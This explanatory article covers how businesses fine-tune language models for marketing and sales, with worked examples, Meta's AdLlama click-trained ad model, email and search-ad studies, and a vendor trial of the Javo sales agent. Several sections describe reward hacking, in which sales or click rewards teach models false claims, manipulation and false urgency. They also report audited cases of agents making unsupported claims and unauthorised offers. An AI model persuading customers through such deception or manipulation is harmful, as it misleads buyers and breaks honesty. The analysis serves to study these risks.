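# Language models fine-tuned for marketing, persuasion and sales: effects, law and provider rules

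## How a business adapts a language model for selling

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta train general models on very large collections of text, and other businesses build products on top of them. A business can use a model to draft advertisements, answer questions about a product or talk a hesitant customer through a purchase. Some businesses also train the model further themselves, using old advertisements, click records or sales conversations, so that it sells better.

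The provider is the company that trains and releases a general model, called the base model. The deployer is the business that adapts or runs the model to sell. Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller, specialised body of data. In an invented example, Larkfield, an online mattress retailer, wants a chat assistant that can close a sale after its staff have gone home.

### Prompting or training

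Larkfield can have a working assistant without training a model. It writes a prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and adds software that finds the right product sheet and pastes it in (engineers call this retrieval). Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends supervised training for tone, format and following instructions, and retrieval for entirely new knowledge. So Larkfield's prices and materials belong in the catalogue, while training can teach the model a manner of selling.

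Most businesses seem to adapt a model only by prompting it, though the figures are rough. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. Fourteen teams used models as supplied, five fine-tuned them on example answers at least some of the time, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. Teams complained that tuning took a lot of work and that they had to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Pan and colleagues present their results as qualitative evidence and warn against treating them as estimates of how common each practice is.

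The surveys are larger but not much more reliable. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, which drew 1,340 responses in late 2025, 57% of organisations were not fine-tuning. LangChain sells tools for building agents, and 63% of its respondents worked in technology. Yaron (2025), in *The 2025 AI Engineering Report*, found that 41% of surveyed engineers were fine-tuning, which is roughly consistent with LangChain's figure, while DataTalks.Club, a community for people who work with data, found 29%. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and reported a move from fine-tuning to prompting, though startups often tuned open models. They give no percentage, and their firm invests in OpenAI. In Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report*, most of the engineers who answered still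 adapt a model's behaviour by rewriting its prompt.

So perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the technically minded teams that answer such surveys fine-tune a model. None of these sources separates selling from other uses, so they don't show how many sales assistants use fine-tuned models.

Speed gives Larkfield a reason to be in the minority. Customers in a live chat will not wait, and a small tuned model can answer faster and more cheaply than a large general one. Four of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had a hard limit on response time, and three of those had tuned their models, including one whose system helps sales staff with customer care. Microsoft describes a similar choice by the property company CoStar, which fine-tuned Ministral-3B, a small model from the French firm Mistral, for home search on its site Homes.com. This is a vendor's account of its own customer, but the reasoning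 is plausible.

### The data

Larkfield already has most of the data it needs. It has years of advertising copy and transcripts of chats between customers and human sales staff, each marked with whether the customer bought. It also has email campaigns in which half the recipients saw one headline and half another, with a click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times the ad appeared) for each. Microsoft says in its documentation that many firms struggle to write enough model answers by hand but often have preference data from user logs and A/B tests, which show different versions to different groups.

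Fine-tuning requires a modest amount of data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. OpenAI suggests thousands to tens of thousands of pairs for training on preferences.

Sales transcripts are less reliable than headline tests for showing which wording persuades customers. Each customer saw only one reply, and some of those who bought had made up their minds before they opened the chat window. A salesperson who happened to get these customers will look more skilled than they are, and the training data will overstate how well that person's phrases work. If Larkfield assigns its two headlines at random, the groups who see them are comparable, so a difference in clicks is stronger evidence that one headline works better.

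### From examples to a tuned model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Larkfield picks chats that ended in a sale and cuts each into a conversation so far, $x$, and the reply the salesperson gave, $y$. Training then works through the reply fragment by fragment and adjusts the weights to make each actual fragment more probable, given everything before it. In symbols, it maximises

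$$\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

added up over all the examples. Nothing in that expression asks whether the reply was a good one. As OpenAI's guide to techniques puts it, the model "will replicate features that it finds in provided pairs." If Larkfield's best closer habitually promised next-day delivery to villages where the van goes once a week, the model picks up the promise along with the charm.

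Preference optimisation trains a model on examples that each contain a prompt and two answers, with the better answer labelled. In direct preference optimisation, a common version, training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the untuned model. A setting called beta controls how closely the new model keeps to the old behaviour. On OpenAI's service it ranges from 0 to 2, and a low value allows larger changes.

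OpenAI's demonstration uses a fictional firm, Good Vibes Corp, that wants a bubbly support assistant. OpenAI generated 500 pairs of answers by asking one model to answer each question twice, once in an outrageously friendly way and once in a terse, factual way, and marked the friendly answer as preferred. A second model graded replies for tone on a scale from 0 to 4. A correct, businesslike reply with little warmth earns 1, while a highly enthusiastic one with several upbeat phrases, emojis or exclamation marks earns 4. The base model averaged 2.525 before tuning. This scale is reasonable for an exercise about tone, but it determines which behavior the training encourages.

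Larkfield can use clicks and sales instead of the grader. It can label the headline with more clicks as the preferred one, or it can train a reward model, a separate model that predicts clicks or sales from text. In reinforcement learning, the assistant then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant's weights towards higher scores. Meta used a reward model and click records to train AdLlama, which writes ads. Larkfield follows OpenAI's recommendation to do supervised training before preference training, so that only fine differences are left to teach in the second stage.

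### Why adapters are small

A base model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers, and a model contains many such matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every entry. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, which has become standard. They freeze the original matrix $W_0$ and train only a correction, which they build by multiplying two thin matrices:

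$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a rank of 16, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they form the adapter. Their product is 4,096 by 4,096, the same shape as the original matrix, so the two can be added. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable values as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. Here that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8% of the number in the full matrix. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the tuned model begins identical to the base model and changes step by step.

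A small adapter can still greatly change a model's behaviour. The product $BA$ is the same size as the whole table, so it can shift all 16.8 million entries at once, although its low rank limits the patterns of change available. LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning, or better, on the language tasks that Hu and colleagues tried.

The savings are in memory and storage. Training software normally keeps several running figures for each weight it adjusts but none for frozen weights. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Using a rank of 4 and adapting only some of the matrices, they also shrank the file saved for each tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred tuned versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including one shared copy of the base model, instead of 35 terabytes.

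Larkfield could therefore keep one base model and swap in different adapters for mattresses, pillows and returning customers. It could also email an adapter to a franchise partner. The file is useless alone, but anyone with the same base model can add it to reproduce Larkfield's sales model. Developers often share adapters. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, found that adapters made up 33% of the links between models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Whether the base model's licence terms also cover the adapter is a separate legal question.

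### Who can see what

Larkfield has to decide where to train the model, which also determines who could notice if the assistant learned something bad. With hosted fine-tuning, it sends its data to another company and trains the model on that company's servers. With open weights, it downloads a publicly available model and trains it on machines it controls. A company that builds its own base model can tune that one, as Meta did.

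| Route | Who holds the training data | Who holds the tuned weights | Who can see the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | Deployer and host | Host | Deployer and host |
| Open weights on the deployer's machines | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| A company tuning its own model | That company | That company | That company |

In a hosted arrangement such as OpenAI's, the customer uploads a file of examples, starts a training job and gets back a model name to call over the internet. Requests go through OpenAI, whose standard interface stores responses for 30 days by default. According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* guide, the company also runs a safety assessment once a training job finishes. OpenAI can therefore inspect what the deployer is teaching the model, though it may not read every transcript. Hosted services can also use adapters, as open-weights deployments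 do, and Microsoft's hosted service uses LoRA.

Larkfield could not sign up to fine-tune a model with OpenAI today. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Tuned models will work only until their base model is retired, which for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide. Other companies, including Microsoft and Together AI, still offer fine-tuning.

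If Larkfield downloads open weights instead, it never needs to send the provider its transcripts, its adapter or its customers' conversations. If it rents the machines, its contract with the cloud company determines what that company may inspect. Some of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study chose open models because regulations kept them from sharing sensitive data. Keeping data private this way also means the provider can monitor only what becomes public. When a company tunes a model it developed itself, it is both provider and deployer, and outsiders see only the finished ads or chats unless the company publishes its methods or a regulator demands them.

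### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and misrepresentation

Larkfield's assistant is supposed to persuade. Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, honest or not, and the other three terms mark ways in which it can go wrong. Regulators and courts apply tests of their own, but in ordinary use the differences are these:

- **Persuasion.** A customer worries about choosing the wrong firmness, and the assistant points out that Larkfield takes mattresses back for 100 nights. It does, and the customer orders.
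- **Manipulation** works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. A customer mentions sleeping badly since her husband died. The assistant keeps returning to the husband and urges her to order tonight. Every sentence might be true.
- **Deception** leads someone to believe something false, and it can do so with true sentences. The assistant writes that the sale ends at midnight. The sale does end at midnight, and Larkfield starts an identical one a minute later.
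- **Misrepresentation** is a claim about a product that its known facts contradict or do not support. The assistant describes a mattress as natural latex when the product sheet lists polyurethane foam. Nobody at Larkfield need have intended this, since models sometimes produce plausible text with nothing behind it.

The same sales technique can be honest persuasion or misrepresentation. "Most side sleepers choose this one" appeals to consensus, and it is misrepresentation unless Larkfield has counted and found it true. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to choose between ads written by a language model and ads written by humans. The ads used appeals to authority, consensus, scarcity and reasoning. People preferred the model's ads 59.1% of the time, and 62.5% of the time when the ad appealed to consensus. People who prefer an ad won't necessarily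 buy the product. But the model wrote these ads from prompts, so a deployer who fine-tunes starts with a model that already writes persuasive copy.

### What a sale rewards

Larkfield now launches its assistant and tracks the conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy. Suppose 2,000 visitors ask whether a foam mattress gets hot. Half of them read that some people find it warm and that a breathable cover helps, and 40 buy. The other half read a false claim that independent tests found it five degrees cooler than its rivals, and 50 buy. Larkfield records conversion rates of 4% and 5%, so it uses the second reply as the preferred one in the next round of training, and the model becomes more likely to cite tests that never took place.

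A model rewarded for sales gets the same reward whether a true claim or a false one led to the sale. The expected reward for a reply is the probability that the customer buys after reading it, so truth affects the reward only by affecting whether the customer buys. Clicks are, if anything, a worse reward, because a person can click on an ad before having any chance to check its claims. Supervised fine-tuning has the same problem, because when Larkfield keeps only the chats that ended in a sale, it also keeps the false claims that helped make those sales.

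A sales-tuned model will not necessarily lie. Honest replies often sell well, and if the training data contains no false claims and the model never tries one, training cannot reward one. The base model's earlier training also makes large changes less likely. A retailer who wants repeat customers could also subtract returns and complaints from the score. This would penalize the sale of the mattress that turned out to be hot, but not of polyurethane sold as latex, because most buyers will never cut it open to check. Returns and complaints also arrive weeks after the sale. Pan and colleagues describe a similar lag for agents that handle insurance approvals, where a mistake shows up later as a financial loss or a patient's delayed approval.

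A more direct fix is to add a second score for accuracy. Larkfield could check every claim in a reply against the product sheet and discard any pair in which the preferred answer fails. But somebody has to write the product sheets carefully, build the checker and review the cases it gets wrong, whereas the sales figures arrive every night without extra work.

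## Meta's AdLlama: ad text trained on clicks

Meta, which owns Facebook, has far more click data than any retailer and has trained a model on that data. Since November 2023 its advertising software has included Text Generation, a feature that suggests rewrites of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can ignore the suggestions, edit them or select some to run, up to five texts per ad, and Facebook's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, all of whom worked at Meta, describe how they trained AdLlama, a new model for this feature, and tested it with real advertisers.

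The feature first ran on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model from Meta. Meta had fine-tuned it on rewritten ads, using supervised learning. A larger Llama model wrote the rewrites, following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question." For a second version, Meta added rewrites by human contractors. The larger model's rewrites were more creative but contained more invented details, while the contractors' were often better but less varied. Both versions learned to imitate ads that somebody had judged to be good, rather than learning from clicks.

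### Seven million pairs

Before Text Generation existed, advertisers could submit several handwritten texts for the same ad. The picture, title and target audience stayed the same, so Meta had many ads that differed only in their text. It kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, paired them, and marked the text in each pair with the higher click-through rate as preferred. This produced about 7 million pairs.

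These pairs are better evidence about wording than Larkfield's sales transcripts, but they are still noisy. An ad with 2,000 showings and a click-through rate of 3% gets about 60 clicks, and chance will often move that number by seven or eight. Two equally good texts can easily differ by ten clicks, and the one with more clicks is still recorded as better. Facebook's software also shows the text that is doing well more often, so the two texts may reach slightly different groups of people.

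Jiang and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model, whose score for a text $y$ written for a prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$. They fitted the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way to turn two scores into the probability that one text beats the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives one Larkfield ad a score of 1.4 and another 0.9. From the gap of 0.5, the formula gives the first ad a 62% chance of having the higher click-through rate. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 11.4 and 10.9 would also give 62%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual winner. The penalty is 0.47 if the first ad won and 0.97 if the second did, in which case training makes a larger adjustment to narrow or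 reverse the gap. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

On pairs it had not seen, the finished reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) used 17,681 headline tests from the news publisher Upworthy and similarly found that a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights was only marginally better than chance at finding the catchiest headline. A weak reward model can still be useful in training because it scores many texts, and a small advantage over chance adds up.

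### Training the writer

For the reinforcement learning stage, Jiang and colleagues started from the second imitation model and used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. The training objective was

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x),\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)\right]$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. The first term is the score from the reward model. The second is a penalty for drift. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The third term charges $\alpha$ for every fragment of text, because without it the model tended to write ads that were too long. If $\alpha$ were 0.01, an ad 20 fragments longer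 than another would need to score at least 0.2 more to be worth writing.

This objective does not reward accuracy. The drift penalty might help a little by keeping AdLlama's writing close to the reference model's, but that imitation model had learned partly from rewrites with invented details.

Training could reliably raise the reward model's scores for the ads, but after a certain number of steps the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which the language model learns to produce text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. They chose a version from before the decline, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgements about which texts were better. AdLlama learned only from past ads written by humans and never received results for its own ads.

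### The trial

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama or to the second imitation model. The trial counted clicks in Facebook's mobile feed on all the direct-response ads these advertisers created in that time, about 640,000 ad variations. Direct-response ads are meant to get an immediate action, such as a click or a purchase.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those without it (p = 0.0296), or roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%, after adjustment for past click-through rate, industry, budget and other differences. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95% interval from less than 1% to about 13%. The unadjusted difference was larger, with rates of 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% without it. AdLlama did not detectably change the number of times ads were shown.

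The trial compared two fine-tuned models, so it measures what training on clicks added to training on examples. It doesn't show how much better AdLlama is than an advertiser writing alone. The results also include ads by advertisers who never used a suggestion. Only about 26% of the advertisers in each group had made an ad with the feature in the months before the trial, so the effect on ads that did use AdLlama's text may well have been larger than 6.7%.

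AdLlama's users also created 18.5% more ad variations (19.9 each, compared with 16.8), but not more ads. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as advertisers liking the suggestions. Some of the extra clicks could have come from the additional variations instead of better wording, because Facebook favours the best-performing version of each ad and had more versions to choose from.

### What the trial did not measure

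Jiang and colleagues didn't measure purchases, sign-ups or revenue. When they call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, they are assuming that the additional people who clicked were about as likely to buy as the others who clicked.

They also report no test of whether AdLlama's texts were accurate, and they don't say how many users complained or how often ads broke Meta's advertising rules. The supplement describes the data and repeats the click analysis with other statistical models, but the only human review it includes is the small comparison that helped select the final version. Some of the extra clicks may therefore have come from claims that advertisers could not support. Researchers at Stanford have examined this problem in simulated sales.

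Meta used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal, though Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a purchase is usually the real goal. If an ad shown 2,000 times gets about 60 clicks, and 2% of the people who click buy, it produces about one sale, which is too few to rank two texts.

Research on news headlines shows more clearly how training purely on clicks can change a model's language. *From What Works to Why It Works*, a study using 23,437 headlines from A/B tests, found that standard fine-tuning on the results raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The tuned model also exaggerated more and used a narrower vocabulary. A modified method that gave the model hypotheses about why readers respond, such as curiosity or a clear protagonist, reduced all three problems, and human evaluators preferred its headlines by 38% to 31.5%. AdLlama's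 drift penalty and early stopping presumably prevented anything so extreme, but Jiang and colleagues published no word counts that would show whether they did.

The advertiser is the main safeguard against false claims, because AdLlama's text runs only if an advertiser selects it. The model's only information about the business is the original ad, which may not mention, for example, whether a shop delivers on Sundays. The shop's owner would know. But the owner wants the ad to sell and has little reason to reject a flattering phrase that is slightly untrue. AdLlama's users also ran more variations, so they had more text to check. Jiang and colleagues do not say how often advertisers rejected or corrected suggestions.

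"Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning" proposes that a future reward model could weight clicks by the likelihood that an advertiser will select the text. This would train the model to write what advertisers approve, which would discourage false claims if advertisers check the text carefully. If they don't, the model would learn which false claims they tend to miss.

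### Marketing emails

Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra applied a similar idea to email in *Causal Alignment* (2024), fine-tuning language models on the results of A/B tests. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) reports that the models' subject lines had a higher click-through rate than human-written ones, a comparison the AdLlama trial lacks. The 2025 paper is mainly about companies whose records, like Larkfield's sales transcripts, do not come from experiments. In such records, a retailer's Christmas subject lines might get more clicks simply because people shop more in December.

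An older design uses click data only to decide what to send. In *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024), ChatGPT picked out the most appealing part of a post as a subject line. A separate reward model, fine-tuned on about 50,000 results from live tests, compared that line with one produced by fixed rules. The company sent ChatGPT's version only if the reward model rated it higher. This precaution was sensible because ChatGPT's version had won in only 40% of the training examples.

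Chicago researchers Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu came closer to measuring sales in their experiments with an online wine retailer. One experiment used a model trained on five years of the company's most successful emails. Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* reports that the model's messages performed about as well as those by human writers and cost far less. Like Meta's earlier models, this one learned by imitation, so the result is weak evidence of what training on purchases would do.

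### Search ads

A search ad has to meet the search engine's criteria before any customer sees it. In *Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising*, Reisenbichler, Reutterer and Schweidel (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on existing search ads to teach it their style. They then steered it towards words from the advertiser's web page and the top ten search results. Software scored the drafts on how well they matched the search, and experts made minor edits to the best one. The researchers did not reward the model for clicks.

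In a campaign for an IT company, these ads got 1,507 clicks, while ads by trained human writers got 530. The model's ads got more clicks because Google showed them nearly three times as often; the two groups had almost the same click-through rate, 4.4%. In Meta's trial, the number of times ads were shown stayed about the same and the click-through rate rose. Both studies report more clicks, but only Meta's suggests that the text appealed more to the people who saw it.

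A later campaign, for a business school in June 2024, also tracked actual conversions. The percentages here follow from the published counts:

| Source of the ads | Showings | Clicks | Click-through rate | Conversions | Conversions per 100 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned GPT-2 with keywords | 24,645 | 3,598 | 14.6% | 76 | 2.1 |
| Trained human writers | 18,882 | 3,200 | 16.9% | 52 | 1.6 |
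| GPT-4, detailed prompt | 17,244 | 2,192 | 12.7% | 7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on ads | 9,256 | 1,063 | 11.5% | 8 | 0.8 |
| Google Gemini, short prompt | 7,890 | 1,255 | 15.9% | 19 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4, short prompt | 261 | 41 | 15.7% | 3 | 7.3 |

The GPT-4 ads with the detailed prompt drew 75% more clicks than the Gemini ads but fewer than half as many conversions. The numbers of conversions are small, and Google decided which ads to show to whom, so this is weak evidence about the models themselves but better evidence that clicks can be a poor guide to sales. The GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on ads did worse than the human writers on every measure in the table.

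### Later systems on large platforms

In *Improving Meta Generative Ad Text using Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025), Nikulkov told software engineers that companies could use AdLlama's training method with their own performance data. According to *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025), clicks have become a central objective in research on ad text, but two large Chinese platforms have since deployed systems that also try to control what the ads claim.

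Baidu, a search company, trains its model on predicted conversions. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that the system raised the share of ad showings that led to both a click and a conversion by 9.19% compared with Baidu's existing system. The reward penalises factual errors and exaggerated or misleading claims. It also penalises overused phrases, because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few successful expressions.

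AdLlama's objective lacked these penalties, but they don't rule out a false claim. Wang and colleagues first state the task as maximising conversions subject to a minimum standard of quality, then combine both into a single reward for training. Suppose a misleading ad scores 0.9 for predicted conversions and loses 0.2 for the claim, while an honest one scores 0.6. The misleading ad still gets the higher reward, at 0.7. Whether this happens in practice depends on how heavily Baidu weights the penalties and how reliably its software detects misleading claims.

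ByteDance removes such text instead. Its system writes different ad titles for different groups of users on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, based on the ads they have clicked before. An office worker might see a product described as a must-have for office workers. In *HLLM-Creator*, Chen, Ran and colleagues (2025) had another language model write the training titles, then filtered out any that contained invented information. The titles are checked again for invented details once the system is running. They concede that titles with made-up details may be better tailored to the user. In a live test, the personalised titles raised ByteDance's advertising metric, Adss, by 0.476%.

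## Javo: a sales agent trained on millions of customer conversations

Javo is a commercial chat agent for shops, hotels and service firms. Unlike an ad or a subject line, it can ask what the customer needs, answer an objection and try again, which gives it more chances to sell but also to make false claims. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes how AISO Boost, the company that sells Javo, trained it, and reports a trial with 14.8 million website visitors. Tannenbaum, the only author, is the company's founder and chief executive, and claims no independent statistical review or registration of the study. The results deserve about as much trust as any vendor's account of its own product, though the tables are unusually detailed and allow some checking.

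### Training

Javo is based on Qwen3-32B, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a licence that allows commercial use. AISO Boost fine-tuned it on 4.6 million conversations, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which a customer wanted to buy something, book something or choose a supplier. It first removed any conversation that mentioned a website in the trial.

The source of the conversations is hard to determine. Tannenbaum describes them as consented and de-identified, and collected by Aiso, another of the company's businesses. A month later, in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) counted about 865,000 records in two tables of Aiso's database, and the main table ends in July 2025. The rest of the 4.6 million may be stored elsewhere. The records analysed in that follow-up are people's chats with OpenAI's GPT models, so some of the "sellers" that Javo learned to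 imitate may have been chatbots.

The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning on 1.65 million examples of sellers' replies. The second was preference optimisation on 190,000 pairs of seller turns from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, the preferred turn came just before progress towards a sale, such as a stated intention to buy, a booking or a sales lead, and the other came just before the customer stalled or left.

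Matching the conversations this way makes it less likely that a reply gets credit for a customer who had already decided to buy, but it can't rule this out, because two people can ask the same question with very different intentions. Only 17.4% of the conversations had a recorded outcome, so for many pairs "progress" probably meant an encouraging sign in the chat.

These pairs don't show whether the winning reply was true, so AISO Boost added 34,000 examples, less than 2% of the training examples, to teach Javo limits. Javo is trained to offer only discounts and terms in the site's policy, make only claims found in the site's catalogue, disclose that it is an AI when a customer asks, and hand over to a person on request.

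The whole training run took 2,240 GPU-hours, or about 70 hours on 32 chips. This is far below the threshold at which European guidance treats a company that modifies a model as a provider under EU law. Tannenbaum cites the LoRA paper but does not say whether Javo is an adapter or had all its weights retrained.

### The trial

From 1 May to 30 September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned their visitors to different versions of the site. On 80 of them, a fifth of visitors saw no agent, and the rest saw either Javo or an agent running on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The other 20 sites already had staff answering live chat, and some of their visitors got the staff instead. Many of the sites came from Tannenbaum's own network of clients and agencies.

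Tannenbaum chose GPT-5.2 because it scored highest on a sales benchmark in a pilot in April. OpenAI has released newer models since. Both agents had the same chat window, greeting, catalogue search and basic instructions, and GPT-5.2 also got sales instructions written by a professional trainer. In the table, "engaged" visitors are those who sent at least one message, about 8% of those who saw either agent.

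| Comparison | Measure | Change with Javo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1% to +14.9% |
| No agent | Conversion, all visitors | +8.0% | +4.1% to +11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | Conversion, engaged visitors | +21.6% | +16.9% to +26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2% to +22.6% |
| Human staff | Conversion, engaged visitors | +0.5% | −5.0% to +6.0% |

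The comparison between Javo and GPT-5.2 among engaged visitors has the best design. Visitors sent their first message before either model had written anything, so the model could not affect who joined the conversation. Almost the same share joined in each group (8.07% and 8.06%).

Javo also behaved more like a salesperson. It asked about the customer's needs before its first recommendation in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2, and proposed a concrete next step in 88%, compared with 68%. General models may not ask for the sale. In the follow-up, Tannenbaum searched 56 first replies by GPT models to people who clearly wanted to buy something, and found no phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". But the trial did not randomise these behaviours, and Tannenbaum acknowledges that it does not identify why Javo sold more.

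The revenue figures are harder to accept. If revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent and 16.9% higher than with GPT-5.2, then it was about 6% lower with GPT-5.2 than with no agent (1.100 ÷ 1.169 = 0.941). The intervals are wide enough that the true loss could be close to zero. Still, it would be odd if a shop lost sales by adding an optional chat window that most visitors ignored.

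The 16.9% rise in total revenue is also hard to reconcile with the 21.6% rise in purchases by people who chat with Javo. If Javo affects only those people and orders stay the same size, they must already account for 78% of revenue. When planning the trial, Tannenbaum assumed that 2.2% of all visitors buy, that 8% of visitors chat and that 8% of those who chat buy. On those assumptions, visitors who chat make up 29% of buyers (0.08 × 0.08 ÷ 0.022), and total revenue should rise by about 6%. Much larger orders from Javo's customers could explain the difference. The planned range for the rise in total revenue was 1% to 4%.

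Javo converted 11.26% of engaged visitors and human staff converted 11.20%, with customers about equally satisfied. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person. This comparison is less reliable than the one with GPT-5.2 because visitors could see before typing that one chat window announced an AI and the other gave an employee's first name, so the two may have attracted different customers.

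There is better evidence that answering questions before a purchase raises sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a large international retail platform with 44,614 shoppers who had asked for help before buying. Some reached a chatbot, while others got an automatic notice that no service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, mostly because more people bought rather than because each buyer spent more. In further tests, it did about as well as human agents, and when it could pass difficult cases to a person, sales were 25% higher than with no service. Some of the researchers worked or consulted for the platform, but others had no financial connection to it.

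Everyone in that experiment had asked for help, whereas Javo's 10.0% gain is an average over all visitors, most of whom never opened the chat. If the whole gain came from the 8% who did, and they would otherwise have spent as much as the average visitor, Javo more than doubled their spending. They would probably have spent more than average anyway, in which case a smaller percentage increase would explain the gain. Even so, Javo's result implies a considerably larger effect per conversation than Fang and colleagues measured.

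### How often Javo made things up

Auditors read 2,000 conversations from each agent without knowing which agent had written them. They marked a claim as unsupported if the site's data for that day did not back it up, for example "This sofa ships in 3 days" when the listed shipping time was four to six weeks. The trial also tracked returns, cancellations and complaints.

| Measure | Javo | Comparison |
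|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, share of agent's turns | 0.15% | GPT-5.2: 0.56% |
| False scarcity, false urgency or invented popularity, share of turns | 0.01% | GPT-5.2: 0.05% |
| Unauthorised offers | 0 | GPT-5.2: 3 |
| Orders returned | 4.0% | No agent: 4.1% |
| Bookings cancelled | 11.9% | No agent: 12.2% |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | No agent: 0.20 |

These percentages represent small numbers of cases. The median conversation with Javo had eight messages, about four of them from the agent, so the auditors read roughly 8,000 of its turns and found about 12 unsupported claims. GPT-5.2's conversations were shorter, and the same calculation gives about 34 claims in 6,000 turns, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

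The evidence on unauthorised offers is much weaker. If both agents made them equally often, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three came from GPT-5.2. Finding none in 2,000 conversations is also compatible with a true rate of about one in 700. During the five-month trial, monitoring for unauthorised discounts led the company to pause an agent on two sites. Tannenbaum does not name the agent, so Javo may have made unauthorised offers outside the audited sample.

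The 0.15% rate applies to each turn, so a million conversations with four agent turns each would contain about 6,000 unsupported claims. GPT-5.2, at three turns per conversation, would make about 17,000. The same calculation gives an estimate of 2,700 for the 452,000 visitors who chatted with Javo in the trial, and six a week for Larkfield, which has 1,000 chats a week. These figures are rough because they treat the median conversation length as the average. They also don't distinguish a slightly wrong delivery date from an invented safety feature, because the audit rate doesn't.

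The figures for returns and complaints are reassuring, but they would reveal few problems. Complaints are counted per 1,000 visitors, of whom about 80 chatted. The trial allowed a rise of 0.05 complaints per 1,000 visitors, so Javo could have caused one extra complaint per 1,600 or so chats and still passed. Javo stayed below that limit, but neither measure detects a false claim that the customer never discovers.

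Fang and colleagues likewise found that returns and ratings got no worse. They could not check what their chatbot had told people, because the platform withheld the transcripts for privacy reasons.

### The version without limits

AISO Boost trained another version of Javo without the 34,000 limit examples. It tested this version only on benchmarks, two of which are relevant here.

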